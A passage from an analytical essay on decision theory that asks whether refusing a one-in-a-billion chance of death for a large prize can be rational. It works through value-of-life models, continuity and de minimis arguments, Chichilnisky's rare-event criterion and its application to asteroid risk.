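worth = c·(ℓ/ℓ̄)^η

where η sets how the person trades money against years. The utility of that worth is −exp(−worth/R), where R is the person's risk tolerance. Immediate death means zero remaining years and zero worth, however much money the person had. The payment for taking the pill buys an annuity, which raises spending in every remaining year, and money left after death counts for nothing.

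Howard's main example is a 25-year-old man who can expect to live another 46.2 years and spends $20,000 a year. With η = 2, he would need a 2 per cent rise in spending to make up for a 1 per cent shorter life. His risk tolerance is $6,000, which means he is roughly indifferent between his present situation and equal chances of spending $17,000 or $26,000 a year for life. This corresponds to a relative risk aversion of about 3.3, well within the usual range.

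This man's value of a statistical life is $2.43 million. He would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death for $243 and, at the same rate, a one-in-a-billion chance for about a quarter of a cent. Lowering the interest rate from 10 to 2.5 per cent raises the value only from $1.42 million to $3.62 million. Halving his spending and risk tolerance together only halves the value.

*Your Money or Your Life* (Smith and Keeney, 2005) develops a more detailed model in which people can save and borrow instead of buying an annuity. The model multiplies the utility of each year's spending by an index of health, from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. Its example is Jack, a 30-year-old professor who earns $60,000 a year and can expect another 44.15 years of healthy life. Having limited money is as bad for him as losing 1.97 of those years, which leaves the equivalent of 42.18.

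For Jack, taking the pill means a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 42.18 years, which is equivalent to losing about 1.3 seconds of healthy life. If he spread $220,000 over the years to age 100 at the model's 2 per cent interest rate, he could spend about $5,700 more each year, which would be worth about ten healthy months. Although Jack is risk-averse about money, he should still take the pill without much thought.

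### When no payment is enough

Risk aversion can make people refuse to risk their lives for any amount of money, but only when the chance of death is much larger than the pill's. Howard's 25-year-old charges roughly $2.43 million per statistical life for risks up to about one in a hundred. Above that, his price rises faster than the risk, and it becomes infinite at a 10.3 per cent chance of death, so no prize would persuade him to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers.

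The reason is again the ceiling on his utility. Unlimited money would bring him to a utility of 0 if he survived, and immediate death has a utility of −1. His present prospects, averaged over how long he might live, have a utility of −0.103. With a 10.3 per cent chance of death, even an unlimited prize would therefore leave his expected utility no higher than it is now.

The economist Michael Jones-Lee studied this limit in *The Value of Changes in the Probability of Death or Injury* (1974). Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, builds on his work to define a catastrophic risk as one so likely that no change in wealth can compensate for it. If utility has an upper limit ū when the person is alive, we can find the critical probability by replacing the prize in the earlier formula for q* with unlimited wealth:

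critical probability = [ū − u(w)] / [ū − u_D]

For someone with $100,000, a value of a statistical life of $5 million and a relative risk aversion of 2, the critical probability is about 2 per cent. At a relative risk aversion of 10, it falls to about 0.22 per cent. Jack's is about 4.5 per cent, because unlimited money would give him back only the 1.97 years. Under logarithmic utility there is no critical probability, because utility has no ceiling and a large enough prize can make up for any chance of death short of certainty.

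A person can therefore refuse every offer to play Russian roulette and still maximise expected utility. But the person with $100,000 would need a relative risk aversion of about 20 million to bring their critical probability down to one in a billion. Someone that cautious would refuse to risk half a cent on a fair coin flip, however large the prize.

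## Can it be rational to refuse however small the chance of death?

Even someone that cautious would swallow the pill if the odds were long enough. Under expected utility theory with finite utilities, there is always a chance of death small enough to accept. With A, B and C as in the first section (living with the prize, living without it and dying), the expected utility of accepting a chance q of death, minus the utility of refusing, is

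(1 − q)·u(A) + q·u(C) − u(B) = [u(A) − u(B)] − q·[u(A) − u(C)]

This is positive whenever q is below q*, the indifference point from the first section. If all the utilities are finite, q* is above zero. If u(A) − u(C) is 10³⁰ times as large as u(A) − u(B), the person should refuse a one-in-a-billion chance of death but accept any chance below one in 10³⁰.

Someone who would refuse at every chance therefore has to give up either finite utilities or expected utility theory.

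### Infinitely bad outcomes

If death has a utility of minus infinity, any gamble with a positive chance of death has an expected utility of minus infinity, which is worse than being certain to live without the prize.

If death has a utility of minus infinity, then any option with a positive chance of death has an expected utility of minus infinity. A pile with one lethal pill in a billion therefore ranks equal with a pile in which half the pills are lethal, and both rank equal with certain death. Refusing the pill also has an expected utility of minus infinity, because someone who refuses might have a fatal heart attack the same afternoon. Every option a living person has carries some chance of death, so all of them rank equal and the theory gives no reason to refuse.

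A common way to defend refusing is to give survival lexical priority over money, which means comparing options by their chance of death and considering money only to break ties. Someone who follows this rule would refuse the pill at any odds. But as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) point out in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, an option that is even slightly worse on the first dimension loses, however much better it is on the second. A person with these preferences would give up their life savings to reduce their chance of death by one in a trillion.

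Policies that give priority to avoiding catastrophe face a similar problem. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2019) proves impossibility results for two versions of the principle. These results illustrate how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

### Small steps towards disaster

A more moderate view treats losses as finite and rejects continuity only in extreme cases. In 2001 the philosopher Larry Temkin illustrated this view with a sequence of incomes that starts at over $1 million a year and falls a dollar at a time to zero. A good enough chance of gaining a dollar seems to make up for a small chance of losing one. But if you are well off, no chance of an extra dollar seems worth any chance of losing everything.

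Temkin argued that we can't hold both judgements if we also accept transitivity and substitution, the principle that replacing a prize in a gamble with an equally good one leaves the gamble equally good. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a flaw in his proof, which assumes that a gamble's value is its expected utility. That assumption already implies continuity everywhere.

They offer a better proof. Write [a, p, c] for a gamble that yields a with probability p and c otherwise. Take five outcomes from best to worst, a, b, c, d and e, and assume continuity only between neighbours:

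b ∼ [a, p, c]

c ∼ [b, p′, d]

d ∼ [c, p″, e]

By substitution, we can replace d in the middle line with the gamble that is equally good, and then replace c in the top line with the result:

b ∼ [a, p, [b, p′, [c, p″, e]]]

So b is exactly as good as a compound gamble whose best outcome is a, which is slightly better than b, and whose chance of yielding the disaster e is (1 − p)(1 − p′)(1 − p″). If all three probabilities are one half, that chance is one in eight. With a million outcomes instead of five, the chance of disaster would be unimaginably small but still above zero.

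A series of small steps can connect a long life to immediate death, even though death may look like a sudden drop. Someone with 40 years left to live has about 1.26 billion seconds. We can line up their possible lives, each a second shorter than the one before, ending with immediate death. If the person would always accept some small chance of losing a second in exchange for a large enough chance of gaining one, the proof commits them to accepting some chance of immediate death for one more second of life.

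One way to avoid the conclusion is to reject substitution, which has been controversial since the French economist Maurice Allais attacked it in 1953. A person who values safety might consider a 90 per cent chance of $3,000 as good as $1,000 for certain. If both chances were halved, the same person might reasonably prefer the gamble for $3,000, because neither option would be safe. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that the same conclusion follows without substitution if continuity for small steps applies to gambles as well as outcomes.

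Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prefer to reject continuity for small steps. Somewhere in Temkin's sequence, a satisfactory income gives way to an unsatisfactory one. A person guaranteed a satisfactory life could reasonably refuse to risk an unsatisfactory one for a slight improvement, even though the incomes on either side of the border differ by a dollar. The border is vague, so we can't point to a step where continuity clearly fails. They compare this to the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, yet removing enough grains does.

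This position is coherent but hard to accept in the sequence of shortened lives. Wherever the border lies, a person there would refuse a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of shortening their life by a second, even though it would otherwise lengthen their life by a second. They might say that this second separates a complete life from an incomplete one, but it is hard to believe that one second matters that much.

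### Stefánsson's chain of trade-offs

Stefánsson gets nearly the same result without independence, the axiom that implies substitution. He numbers the outcomes from the worst, O₁, to the best, Oₙ, and assumes continuity between neighbouring outcomes and transitivity of indifference. He replaces independence with a "downward trade-off", the assumption that if the bad outcome in a gamble becomes one step worse, some higher chance of the good outcome, still short of certainty, makes up for it.

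For example, take five outcomes worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to someone who maximises expected value. (Stefánsson's argument doesn't need this assumption, but it gives us numbers.) The chain starts from the second-best outcome:

O₄ ∼ [O₅, 1/2, O₃]

[O₅, 1/2, O₃] ∼ [O₅, 2/3, O₂]

[O₅, 2/3, O₂] ∼ [O₅, 3/4, O₁]

The top line applies continuity to neighbouring outcomes. Each later line makes the bad outcome one step worse and raises the chance of the best outcome to compensate. By transitivity, O₄ is exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the worst outcome. A longer chain would make that chance smaller, but never zero, because no trade-off in the chain requires certainty.

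This already contradicts the claim that no chance of disaster is worth a marginal gain. To get continuity for every set of three outcomes, Stefánsson adds an "upward trade-off", meaning that if the good outcome becomes one step better, some lower chance of it leaves the gamble just as good. He credits Jensen (2012) with earlier deriving continuity everywhere from continuity between neighbouring outcomes, but that derivation relied on independence.

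Stefánsson's most striking example is about society as a whole. Let B be a fantastic future for humanity, and let A be the same future with one additional minute of happy life for one person. Let C be an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an event that prematurely wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruins its prospects of a good future. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe. A planner who follows this rule would never risk C to get A instead of B, however small the risk. But a planner who accepts the assumptions of the chain must accept some chance of catastrophe for that one extra minute.

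Stefánsson blocks the chain by treating catastrophic outcomes separately. He limits continuity between neighbours to ordinary outcomes. He also limits the downward trade-off, so that when the bad outcome goes from ordinary to catastrophic, a higher chance of the good outcome need not make up for it. Without this second limit, the chain could start among ordinary outcomes and reach catastrophic ones through trade-offs. With both limits, a person can satisfy continuity among ordinary outcomes and still refuse to accept any chance of catastrophe for a marginal gain.

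Stefánsson then considers allowing people to risk catastrophe when the improvement is large enough. His example has ten outcomes, of which only O₁ is catastrophic, and an improvement must be at least seven steps to justify any risk of O₁. The person would accept some chance of O₁ to move from O₃ to O₁₀, but no chance to move from O₃ to O₉. This resembles the person in the first section who would risk death for a billion dollars but not for a cent. Such preferences violate expected utility theory, but Stefánsson shows that they are compatible with transitivity and with his weakened conditions. Whether such a person should refuse the pill however small the chance of death depends on whether they count a million francs as a large enough improvement.

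Stefánsson thinks it too extreme to say that no improvement, however large, could justify any chance of catastrophe. But his weakened conditions also allow an odd preference, in which no increase in the chance of a good result makes up for replacing the worst ordinary outcome with the mildest catastrophe, even if that catastrophe is barely worse. This preference isn't contradictory, so it can be logically consistent to refuse however small the chance of death.

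### Driving for ice cream

The refusers' other choices are a better argument against them. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the federal road-safety agency's estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads in the first half of 2026, including pedestrians and motorcyclists. For people in passenger cars, TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives a rate of 0.78 for 2024, or 7.8 deaths per billion miles. At that rate, driving about 225 yards carries a one-in-a-billion chance that someone in the car dies.

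A five-mile round trip to buy ice cream is then about as dangerous as 39 of Chanel's pills. The average overstates the risk to a sober driver wearing a seat belt, and some cars carry several people. But even at a tenth of the average, the trip is about four times as risky as taking one pill, and the reward is an ice cream rather than a million francs.

Let D be the drive, P the pill and H staying at home with neither. Consider someone who makes the trip but refuses the pill:

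1. They prefer the drive to staying at home: D ≻ H.
2. They prefer staying at home to the pill: H ≻ P.
3. By transitivity, they prefer the drive to the pill: D ≻ P.
4. The pill has the better prize and the smaller chance of death, so by dominance P is at least as good as D.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the person must violate transitivity or dominance, or see some difference between the two risks besides their prizes and probabilities.

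This argument doesn't depend on the utility of death or the shape of the utility function, so it applies to all the theories above. Someone who thinks death is infinitely bad, or who rejects continuity or, like Chichilnisky, monotone continuity, still has to rank the pill at least as high as the drive if they respect dominance. No theory that respects transitivity and dominance can fit both choices if it treats the two deaths as the same outcome. The argument also applies directly to Chanel's colleagues, because it requires only that someone refuse the pill at a one-in-a-billion chance of death, not at every chance, however small.

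Some people might see death by pill as a different outcome from death on the road, because dying for money would be shameful or because they control a car but not a random draw. If death by pill is worse, dominance no longer applies, but it would have to be far worse to justify refusing. In the last section, someone with $100,000 and a relative risk aversion of 10 needed a value of a statistical life above $11 trillion to refuse. If the same person values an ordinary risk of death at $5 million per statistical life, death by pill must be more than two million times as bad as an ordinary death, a difference too large for embarrassment to explain.

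The drive might also be worth more than it seems. Without driving, people would lose jobs and friends, so they may see each trip as part of a way of life worth far more than an ice cream. But they could skip this trip and still keep that way of life.

### Does ordinary behaviour settle the matter?

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the risks people take don't show what rationality requires. Many people cross a busy street to hunt for a bargain, but someone who refuses to isn't necessarily unreasonable. Stefánsson agrees. This is a fair defence of a person who refuses both the pill and the drive, but not of one who refuses the pill and drives for ice cream, because the argument they are answering is about that combination. That person could be consistent by either taking the pill or giving up the drive, though giving up the drive would also mean giving up countless other small conveniences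 that are at least as risky as the pill.

Stefánsson also suggests that people may not think of the possible catastrophe when they take everyday risks. If so, their driving doesn't show that they prefer risking death to staying at home. This probably explains some of the contrast, because the pill question makes people think about death and a trip for ice cream does not. But it implies that people would stop making frivolous trips once they learned the figures, and it is hard to imagine many doing so.

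Small risks do add up, but that is a stronger objection to driving than to taking the pill, which is offered only once. At the passenger-car death rate, driving 10,000 miles a year for 50 years carries about a 1 in 250 chance of death, nearly four million times the risk of taking the pill.

Repeated offers create a problem for someone who always refuses. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that a person who repeatedly turns down tiny risks may give up very large gains, while the total risk they avoid is still very small. If Chanel offered the pill a thousand times, somebody who refused every time would give up a billion francs, about $170 million, to avoid a total chance of death of one in a million, which is a tenth of the risk of a general anaesthetic.

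They answer that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing is not. This could apply to someone who would take a thousand pills but not one. But for anyone with a concave utility function, one pill is a better deal than a thousand, because the first million francs adds more utility than any later million and the risk is the same each time.

### Ignoring tiny chances

Unlike the refusers, some philosophers argue that we should ignore chances this small. According to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 as a solution to the St Petersburg paradox. The philosopher Bradley Monton gave the idea its modern name. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however good or bad the outcomes. If one in a billion counts as very small, then on his view we should ignore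 the risk of death and take the pill for the money.

The main defence of refusing is that expected utility theory leads to terrible choices when tiny chances come with enormous prizes. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes the standard example, Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging". A stranger offers to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days for a little money. You don't believe it, but you can't be certain it is false. If your utility has no upper limit, the stranger can keep raising the promise until paying has the higher expected utility. Monton objects that people who choose this way will almost certainly end up poor and "on death's door" for no good reason.

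In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) uses "fanaticism" for the view that any finite sacrifice is worth making for a tiny chance of a large enough gain, or to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough loss. He defends a middle position, that a range of attitudes to such gambles is rationally permissible.

At ordinary values of life, Monton's view and expected utility theory both imply that a person should swallow the pill, so the pill gives us no reason to prefer one over the other. A person can also refuse the mugger without ignoring any probabilities, if their utility has an upper limit that isn't too high. The CARA function in the last section has a limit like this.

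Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues instead that our evidence is often too weak to support very small probabilities. This is reasonable when a stranger claims to have magical powers, but it doesn't apply to the pill, because its odds are given in the question.

Aven and Seif (2022) observe in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle* that ignoring small risks is common in practical risk analysis. "De minimis" is the legal term for something too small to matter. Ignoring small risks often makes sense as a way to save time, but it faces several objections as a principle of rational choice.

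Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, repeat the philosopher Martin Peterson's complaint that any exact threshold for ignoring risks is arbitrary, because there is no good reason to ignore a risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. Peterson proposes a vague threshold instead, but small risks would still add up. If eight billion people each swallowed one of Chanel's pills, about eight would die, even though the threshold would have allowed each person to ignore the risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that we would have to apply the threshold to whole populations over time, and nobody has enough information to do that.

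The risks you may ignore also depend on how you describe the options. If the threshold is one in a million, you can ignore the risk from each of 2,000 pills taken one at a time, but not the same total risk if you swallow them together. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore improbable states are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. For the same money, they wouldn't care whether the pile of a billion pills contained one lethal pill or two.

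Lundgren and Stefánsson describe two playground paints that are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. If we ignore that risk, we must judge the paints equally good. That judgment violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one.

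More sophisticated versions of the view also have problems. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which small chances to ignore leads either back to fanaticism or to circular preferences. Kosonen finds that people who ignore small chances are vulnerable to "money pumps", series of choices that leave them with a sure loss.

These theories can't justify driving while refusing the pill, because any probability threshold that lets you ignore the drive's risk also lets you ignore the pill's smaller one. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, avoids this problem by using abnormality instead of probability. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A very late bus needs one, such as a breakdown, but a strong poker hand doesn't. On this theory, we may ignore sufficiently abnormal risks and weigh the rest by their probabilities as usual.

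A fatal crash needs a special explanation, while drawing the lethal pill is just bad luck in a fair draw. So a person might be allowed to ignore the danger of the drive but not the danger of the pill. If they also thought that no prize could make up for a chance of death they had to consider, this would explain why they take the drive and refuse the pill. But they would still violate dominance, because the drive offers the smaller prize and the greater chance of death.

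Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, object that the worst dangers are sometimes the most abnormal. Extreme levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are both more abnormal and more deadly than ordinary levels, so the theory could let people ignore the levels that matter most. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replies that people may ignore such risks but don't have to. That permission might excuse the driver who refuses the pill, but it would also excuse a committee that chose the more carcinogenic of two equally priced paints for a playground.

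## Does adding a separate weight for the worst outcome fit the answers better?

Chichilnisky would give tiny chances of disaster extra weight, whereas some philosophers would ignore them. She adds a second term to expected utility, in which a catastrophe counts the same however improbable it is. If that term is large enough, a person will refuse the pill no matter how many harmless pills are in the pile.

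### Three axioms

In *The topology of fear*, Chichilnisky treats a gamble as a list of utilities, one for each possible state of the world. A ranking W gives every gamble a number, and she requires three things of it:

1. W is linear and continuous. If we add two gambles together state by state, their numbers add up too, and two gambles with nearly the same utility in every state get nearly the same number.
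2. W is sensitive to rare events.
3. W is sensitive to frequent events.

She defines sensitivity through its opposite. A ranking is insensitive to rare events if, for any two gambles, there is a probability ε so small that changing what happens in events less likely than ε never affects which gamble ranks higher. It is insensitive to frequent events if the same holds for events more likely than 1 − ε.

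Expected utility satisfies the first and third axioms but not the second. Suppose the expected utility of gamble f exceeds that of gamble g by d, and all utilities lie between −M and M. Changing a gamble's outcomes in an event of probability ε moves its expected utility by at most 2Mε. If ε is less than d/(4M), f still has the higher expected utility after any such change to both gambles.

Her first theorem is that a ranking satisfies Arrow's monotone continuity exactly when it is insensitive to rare events. The events in a vanishing sequence eventually become less likely than any ε, so a ranking that is insensitive to rare events satisfies the axiom. In the other direction, if changes to ever less likely events can reverse a ranking, we can build a vanishing sequence from those events that violates the axiom. (Her proof measures events by their length, which fails on an infinite line, because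 the stretch beyond any number is infinitely long. It works on a finite segment, which she also allows.)

"Insensitive" is a loaded word for this property, because expected utility theory does take rare events into account. Under the theory, someone with a value of a statistical life of $5 million would turn down a cent if it came with a three-in-a-billion chance of death.

The second theorem gives the form of every ranking that satisfies all three axioms:

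W = λ·(expected utility) + (1 − λ)·(worst-case term)

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and the worst-case term comes from a "purely finitely additive measure", an unusual kind of probability.

### Countable and finite additivity

Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means that if you split an event into separate pieces, the probabilities of the pieces add up to the probability of the whole, even if the list of pieces never ends. Finite additivity guarantees this only when the number of pieces is finite. A purely finitely additive measure has no countably additive part.

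For example, imagine that someone picks a whole number in a way that gives each number zero chance of being picked. Then for any limit you name, even a trillion, the chance that their number is below it is also zero, although they certainly picked some number.

On the real line, Chichilnisky's main example gives a weight of 1 to any set that contains everything beyond some point, and 0 to all other sets. If a gamble's utility approaches a limit as we move along the line, the worst-case term is that limit.

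The rule fails for some sets, such as the numbers whose whole part is even. Neither this set nor the rest of the line contains everything beyond some point, so both get 0, although together they make up the whole line. That breaks even finite additivity. A complete rule would have to divide the weight between the two sets, and do the same for every other such split. Mathematicians can use the axiom of choice to prove that complete rules exist, but the proof doesn't provide one that anybody could apply. Chichilnisky (2011), in *Catastrophic Risks with Finite or Infinite States*, accepts that in some cases we therefore can't construct an algorithm to make the decision.

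### A fixed charge for any chance of death

Blasco and Chichilnisky apply the criterion to the pill with a value of life l of $3 million and a prize r of $220,000. They assume that utility is linear in money and, as in their earlier model, that people keep the prize after dying. The value of taking a pill that kills with probability p is then

W = λ·[p·r + (1 − p)·(l + r)] + (1 − λ)·r = λ·(1 − p)·l + r

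Refusing is worth l. As the pile grows and p approaches zero, W approaches λl + r, which is less than l whenever λ is below

(l − r)/l = 2,780,000/3,000,000 ≈ 0.927

A person with a λ below 0.927 therefore refuses at every probability, which no version of expected utility theory with finite utilities allows.

To see what else the criterion implies, we can solve for the smallest payment the person would accept:

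smallest payment = (1 − λ)·l + λ·p·l

The second part is an ordinary price for risk, which shrinks with p. The first part is a fixed charge for adding any possibility of death at all. Here are the payments for λ = 0.92, next to those of someone who simply maximises expected utility:

| Chance of death | Payment at λ = 0.92 | Payment under expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | $240,000 | $0.003 |
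| One in a million | $240,003 | $3 |
| One in a thousand | $242,760 | $3,000 |
| One in ten | $516,000 | $300,000 |

This person turns down $220,000 for a one-in-a-billion chance of death. But if we double the prize to $440,000, the same person accepts any chance of death up to 7.2 per cent, or about one in 14. It is hard to believe that many of Chanel's refusers were like this.

Small differences in λ also matter far too much. At λ = 0.93 the fixed charge is $210,000, and the remaining $10,000 of the prize makes up for a 0.36 per cent chance of death, so a person with this λ takes a pill from a pile of 280. A person with a λ of 0.92 refuses a pill from a pile of any size.

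Blasco and Chichilnisky suggest that different values of λ can explain three kinds of people: those who accept, those who find the chance of death too high, and those who would refuse however small it was. In their example the middle group hardly exists. To refuse at one in a billion but accept at some smaller chance, a person's λ must be above the cutoff by less than about a billionth. (If only survivors get the prize, as in Chanel's question, the cutoff rises to about 0.932 and the same problem remains.)

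The fixed charge applies to everything else the person does. At λ = 0.92, they would refuse any act that adds a possibility of death unless it was worth more than $240,000 to them. For example, if staying at home were perfectly safe, they wouldn't cross the road for $200,000. A different λ doesn't avoid this, because anyone who refuses the pill under this criterion must have a fixed charge of about $220,000 or more.

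A person who stays at home without taking the pill could also die. If the dead get nothing either way, the worst-case term is the same for both options, so the choice depends only on expected utility and the person should take the pill. If the dead keep the prize, as Blasco and Chichilnisky assume, the worst-case term favours the pill, because dying with $220,000 counts as better than dying without it.

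The criterion can therefore explain a refusal only if the person thinks staying at home carries no chance of death. If the second term really is the worst outcome, the criterion also respects dominance, so it can't justify refusing the pill while driving for ice cream.

### Where is the lethal pill?

In their example, Blasco and Chichilnisky lay the pills out along a line, with the lethal one between 0 and 1. Their second term is the outcome very close to 0, not really the worst outcome, and it equals the outcome of dying only because they put the lethal pill there.

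If we move that pill to the stretch between 1 and 2, the second term becomes the outcome of surviving with the prize. The same person, with a λ of 0.92, would then accept any chance of death up to about 8 per cent. A person's decision should not depend on whether the lethal pill comes first or second.

This problem is hard to fix because the first axiom requires W to be linear, and the worst outcome of a gamble is not. In an example from Chichilnisky's 2011 paper, one gamble pays 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, and another pays 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The worst outcome of each is 0, but their sum pays 1 in both states, so its worst outcome is 1 rather than 0 + 0. A linear term has to fix in advance which improbable states matter, so it will miss a catastrophe in any other state.

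### A billion is a finite number

The theorem may not apply to the pill at all. Its second term requires a purely finitely additive measure, and none exists when the number of states is finite, because finite and countable additivity are then the same. Chichilnisky proves that her approach agrees with expected utility theory when there are no rare events, for example when the probabilities of all the events under consideration have a lower bound above zero. In a pile of a billion pills, that bound is one in a billion, so drawing the lethal pill is not a rare event by her definition.

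Blasco and Chichilnisky avoid this problem by assigning each pill a segment of a continuous line, which we can divide into smaller and smaller parts. But nothing in Chanel's question corresponds to those parts, because you swallow a single pill and only one of the billion is lethal.

In her 2011 paper, Chichilnisky proposes adding the worst outcome directly to the expected value in the finite case. She states that the result is sensitive to both rare and frequent events, though no longer linear. The formula is at least usable, since it includes the worst outcome wherever it occurs.

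But her proofs don't support the claim about rare events. To show that expected utility is insensitive to them, she chooses an ε so small that no event is less likely than ε, so there is no rare event whose payoff could be changed. That argument works for every ranking on a finite set of states, including the one she proposes. Her second definition considers only small changes to the payoff in the catastrophic state. Small enough changes can't reverse a strict preference under any ranking that varies continuously with payoffs, so her proposal is insensitive by that definition too.

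### Older criteria with a worst-case term

Other economists had already found better foundations for combining expected utility with the worst outcome. Gilboa's *A Combination of Expected Utility and Maxmin Decision Criteria* (1988) gave axioms for rules under which an option's value increases with both its expected utility and its minimum utility. Jean-Yves Jaffray's *Choice under risk and the security factor* (1988) weakened the independence and continuity axioms so that preferences could depend on expected utility and on a "security level", the worst outcome an option could have.

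These rules can explain Allais's findings. In the example from the last section, the sure $1,000 has a security level of $1,000. When both chances are halved, both options have a security level of zero, so the $1,000 loses its security advantage and the person can prefer the gamble for $3,000.

Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003), in *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, allow extra weight for the best outcome as well:

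V = (1 − a − b)·(expected utility) + a·(worst outcome) + b·(best outcome)

The weight b can explain why people buy lottery tickets. If b is zero, a case they call "pure pessimism", the formula is the finite version of Chichilnisky's criterion, with a equal to 1 − λ. They motivate the formula by noting that people distinguish sharply between certain, possible and impossible outcomes. The fixed charge comes from this distinction, because the first lethal pill in a pile makes death possible and the second makes hardly any difference.

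Their model also lets people ignore some events when they look for the worst outcome. If a person ignored fatal accidents at home but not the lethal pill, the worst-case term would no longer cancel. But the model gives ignored events a probability of zero, so this person would have to believe that they couldn't die at home. This may describe how people think when they aren't thinking about death, but it isn't a good reason to refuse the pill.

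*Worst-case expected utility* (2015) offers a more sensible interpretation of the extra weight. It adds a state of the world in which every option turns out as badly as it could, to represent contingencies that nobody foresaw, and then applies expected utility as usual. On this reading, 1 − λ is the probability of the extra state.

A person with a λ of 0.92 would then act as if the pill had an 8 per cent chance of killing them, 80 million times the stated chance. That is far too much suspicion for an imaginary game in which the odds are part of the rules.

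There is also some evidence against these models in situations like the pill experiment. *Security and Potential Level Preferences with Thresholds* reports that people's choices systematically violate the models of Gilboa and Jaffray when bad outcomes have low probabilities, and suggests that people may consider the worst outcome only when its probability is above some threshold. If so, the extra weight would disappear for very unlikely outcomes, which are the ones Chichilnisky wants it for.

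### Hammond's infinitesimal probabilities

Hammond wants to treat rare events separately without giving up countable additivity, which lets us find the probability of an interval by integrating a density function. He suggests giving extremely rare events an infinitesimal probability ε, which is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. Expected utility then has an ordinary part and an infinitesimal part. We compare the ordinary parts of two options first, and use the infinitesimal parts only to break ties.

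With A, B and C again standing for living with the prize, living without it and dying, a pill with an infinitesimal chance of death has an expected utility of

u(A) − ε·[u(A) − u(C)]

The ordinary part is u(A), which is greater than u(B), so the person should take the pill even for a cent. Hammond's approach therefore gives the opposite advice to Chichilnisky's. It has an advantage over ignoring tiny risks, because it favours the safer of two otherwise identical playground paints.

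This approach can't explain the refusals, though. One in a billion is an ordinary number, not an infinitesimal, so for Chanel's question the approach reduces to expected utility theory.

Hammond proved his main result about infinitesimal probabilities for finite sets of states, which Chichilnisky's theorem doesn't cover. He conjectures that infinitesimal probabilities could be part of a larger theory that also includes his account of risks that no money can compensate for and a method for revising a decision model after something unforeseen happens. He leaves it to future research to show that these parts fit together.

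### What the extra weight gets right

The best argument for Chichilnisky's criterion is that it explains the person in the first section who would risk death for a billion dollars but never for a cent. A fixed charge of $240,000 is far less than a billion dollars and far more than a cent. Chanel and Chichilnisky point out that this also fits the people who said they refused because the prize was too small.

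The criterion also explains better than expected utility theory why people changed their minds between the surveys. At λ = 0.93 and a value of life of $3 million, a person accepts the pill. If having children raises that value by 5 per cent, to $3.15 million, the fixed charge rises to $220,500 and they refuse. Expected utility theory required the value of life to rise thirty-million-fold to explain the same change.

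But only people who happen to be close to the cutoff would be swayed so easily. The criterion also has two adjustable numbers, λ and l, which can be set to fit any answer to a single yes-or-no question, so the surveys hardly test it.

Chanel and Chichilnisky's detention experiment asked people more questions, and 52 per cent of the 50 participants departed from expected utility theory once a catastrophic outcome was involved. The result is evidence against the theory as a description of how people choose, but it gives little support to this particular alternative. The new axiom only denies that monotone continuity always holds, so it is compatible with a great many patterns of choice.

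Chichilnisky (2010), in *The Foundations of Probability with Black Swans*, argues that her approach may be better than theories that distort probabilities, because it keeps probabilities linear and is easier to explain and use. But no version has all these advantages, because the linear version depends on measures that nobody can fully write down, and the version that is easy to use isn't linear.

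She also compares the criterion to sensible rules that people already follow. An investor might maximise expected returns while limiting losses in a crash, and a grid operator might maximise expected electricity supply while minimising the probability of a blackout. The criterion matches the investor's rule well but not the grid operator's, because its worst-case term stays the same however improbable a blackout becomes, as long as one remains possible.

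### Asteroids

The most detailed application of the criterion is to human extinction. In *Asteroids*, Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) consider asteroids 16 kilometres across, which strike the Earth about once every 100 million years. They assume that an impact would destroy $120 trillion of value a year from then on, and that none will happen in the next 30 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the expected loss is about $500 million, compared with roughly $10 trillion for gradual global warming. They reasonably find it hard to accept that extinction should count for so little.

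Their solution is to add a term for the worst case. They value extinction at $600 trillion, based on $50,000 per life, and give it a weight of 1 in 100,000, which comes to $6 billion. (At $50,000 each, $600 trillion is the value of 12 billion lives, far more than the "current population" they mention.) They compare this with a $66 trillion loss from catastrophic global warming and conclude that preventing asteroid impacts deserves about a tenth as much money as preventing warming. That would be $170 million a year, compared with the $3.9 million they say is actually spent.

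The arithmetic is wrong, because $6 billion is about one eleven-thousandth of $66 trillion, not a tenth. At the correct ratio, the criterion would give an asteroid budget of about $155,000, a cut of 96 per cent. Getting a tenth would require raising the weight from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 90.

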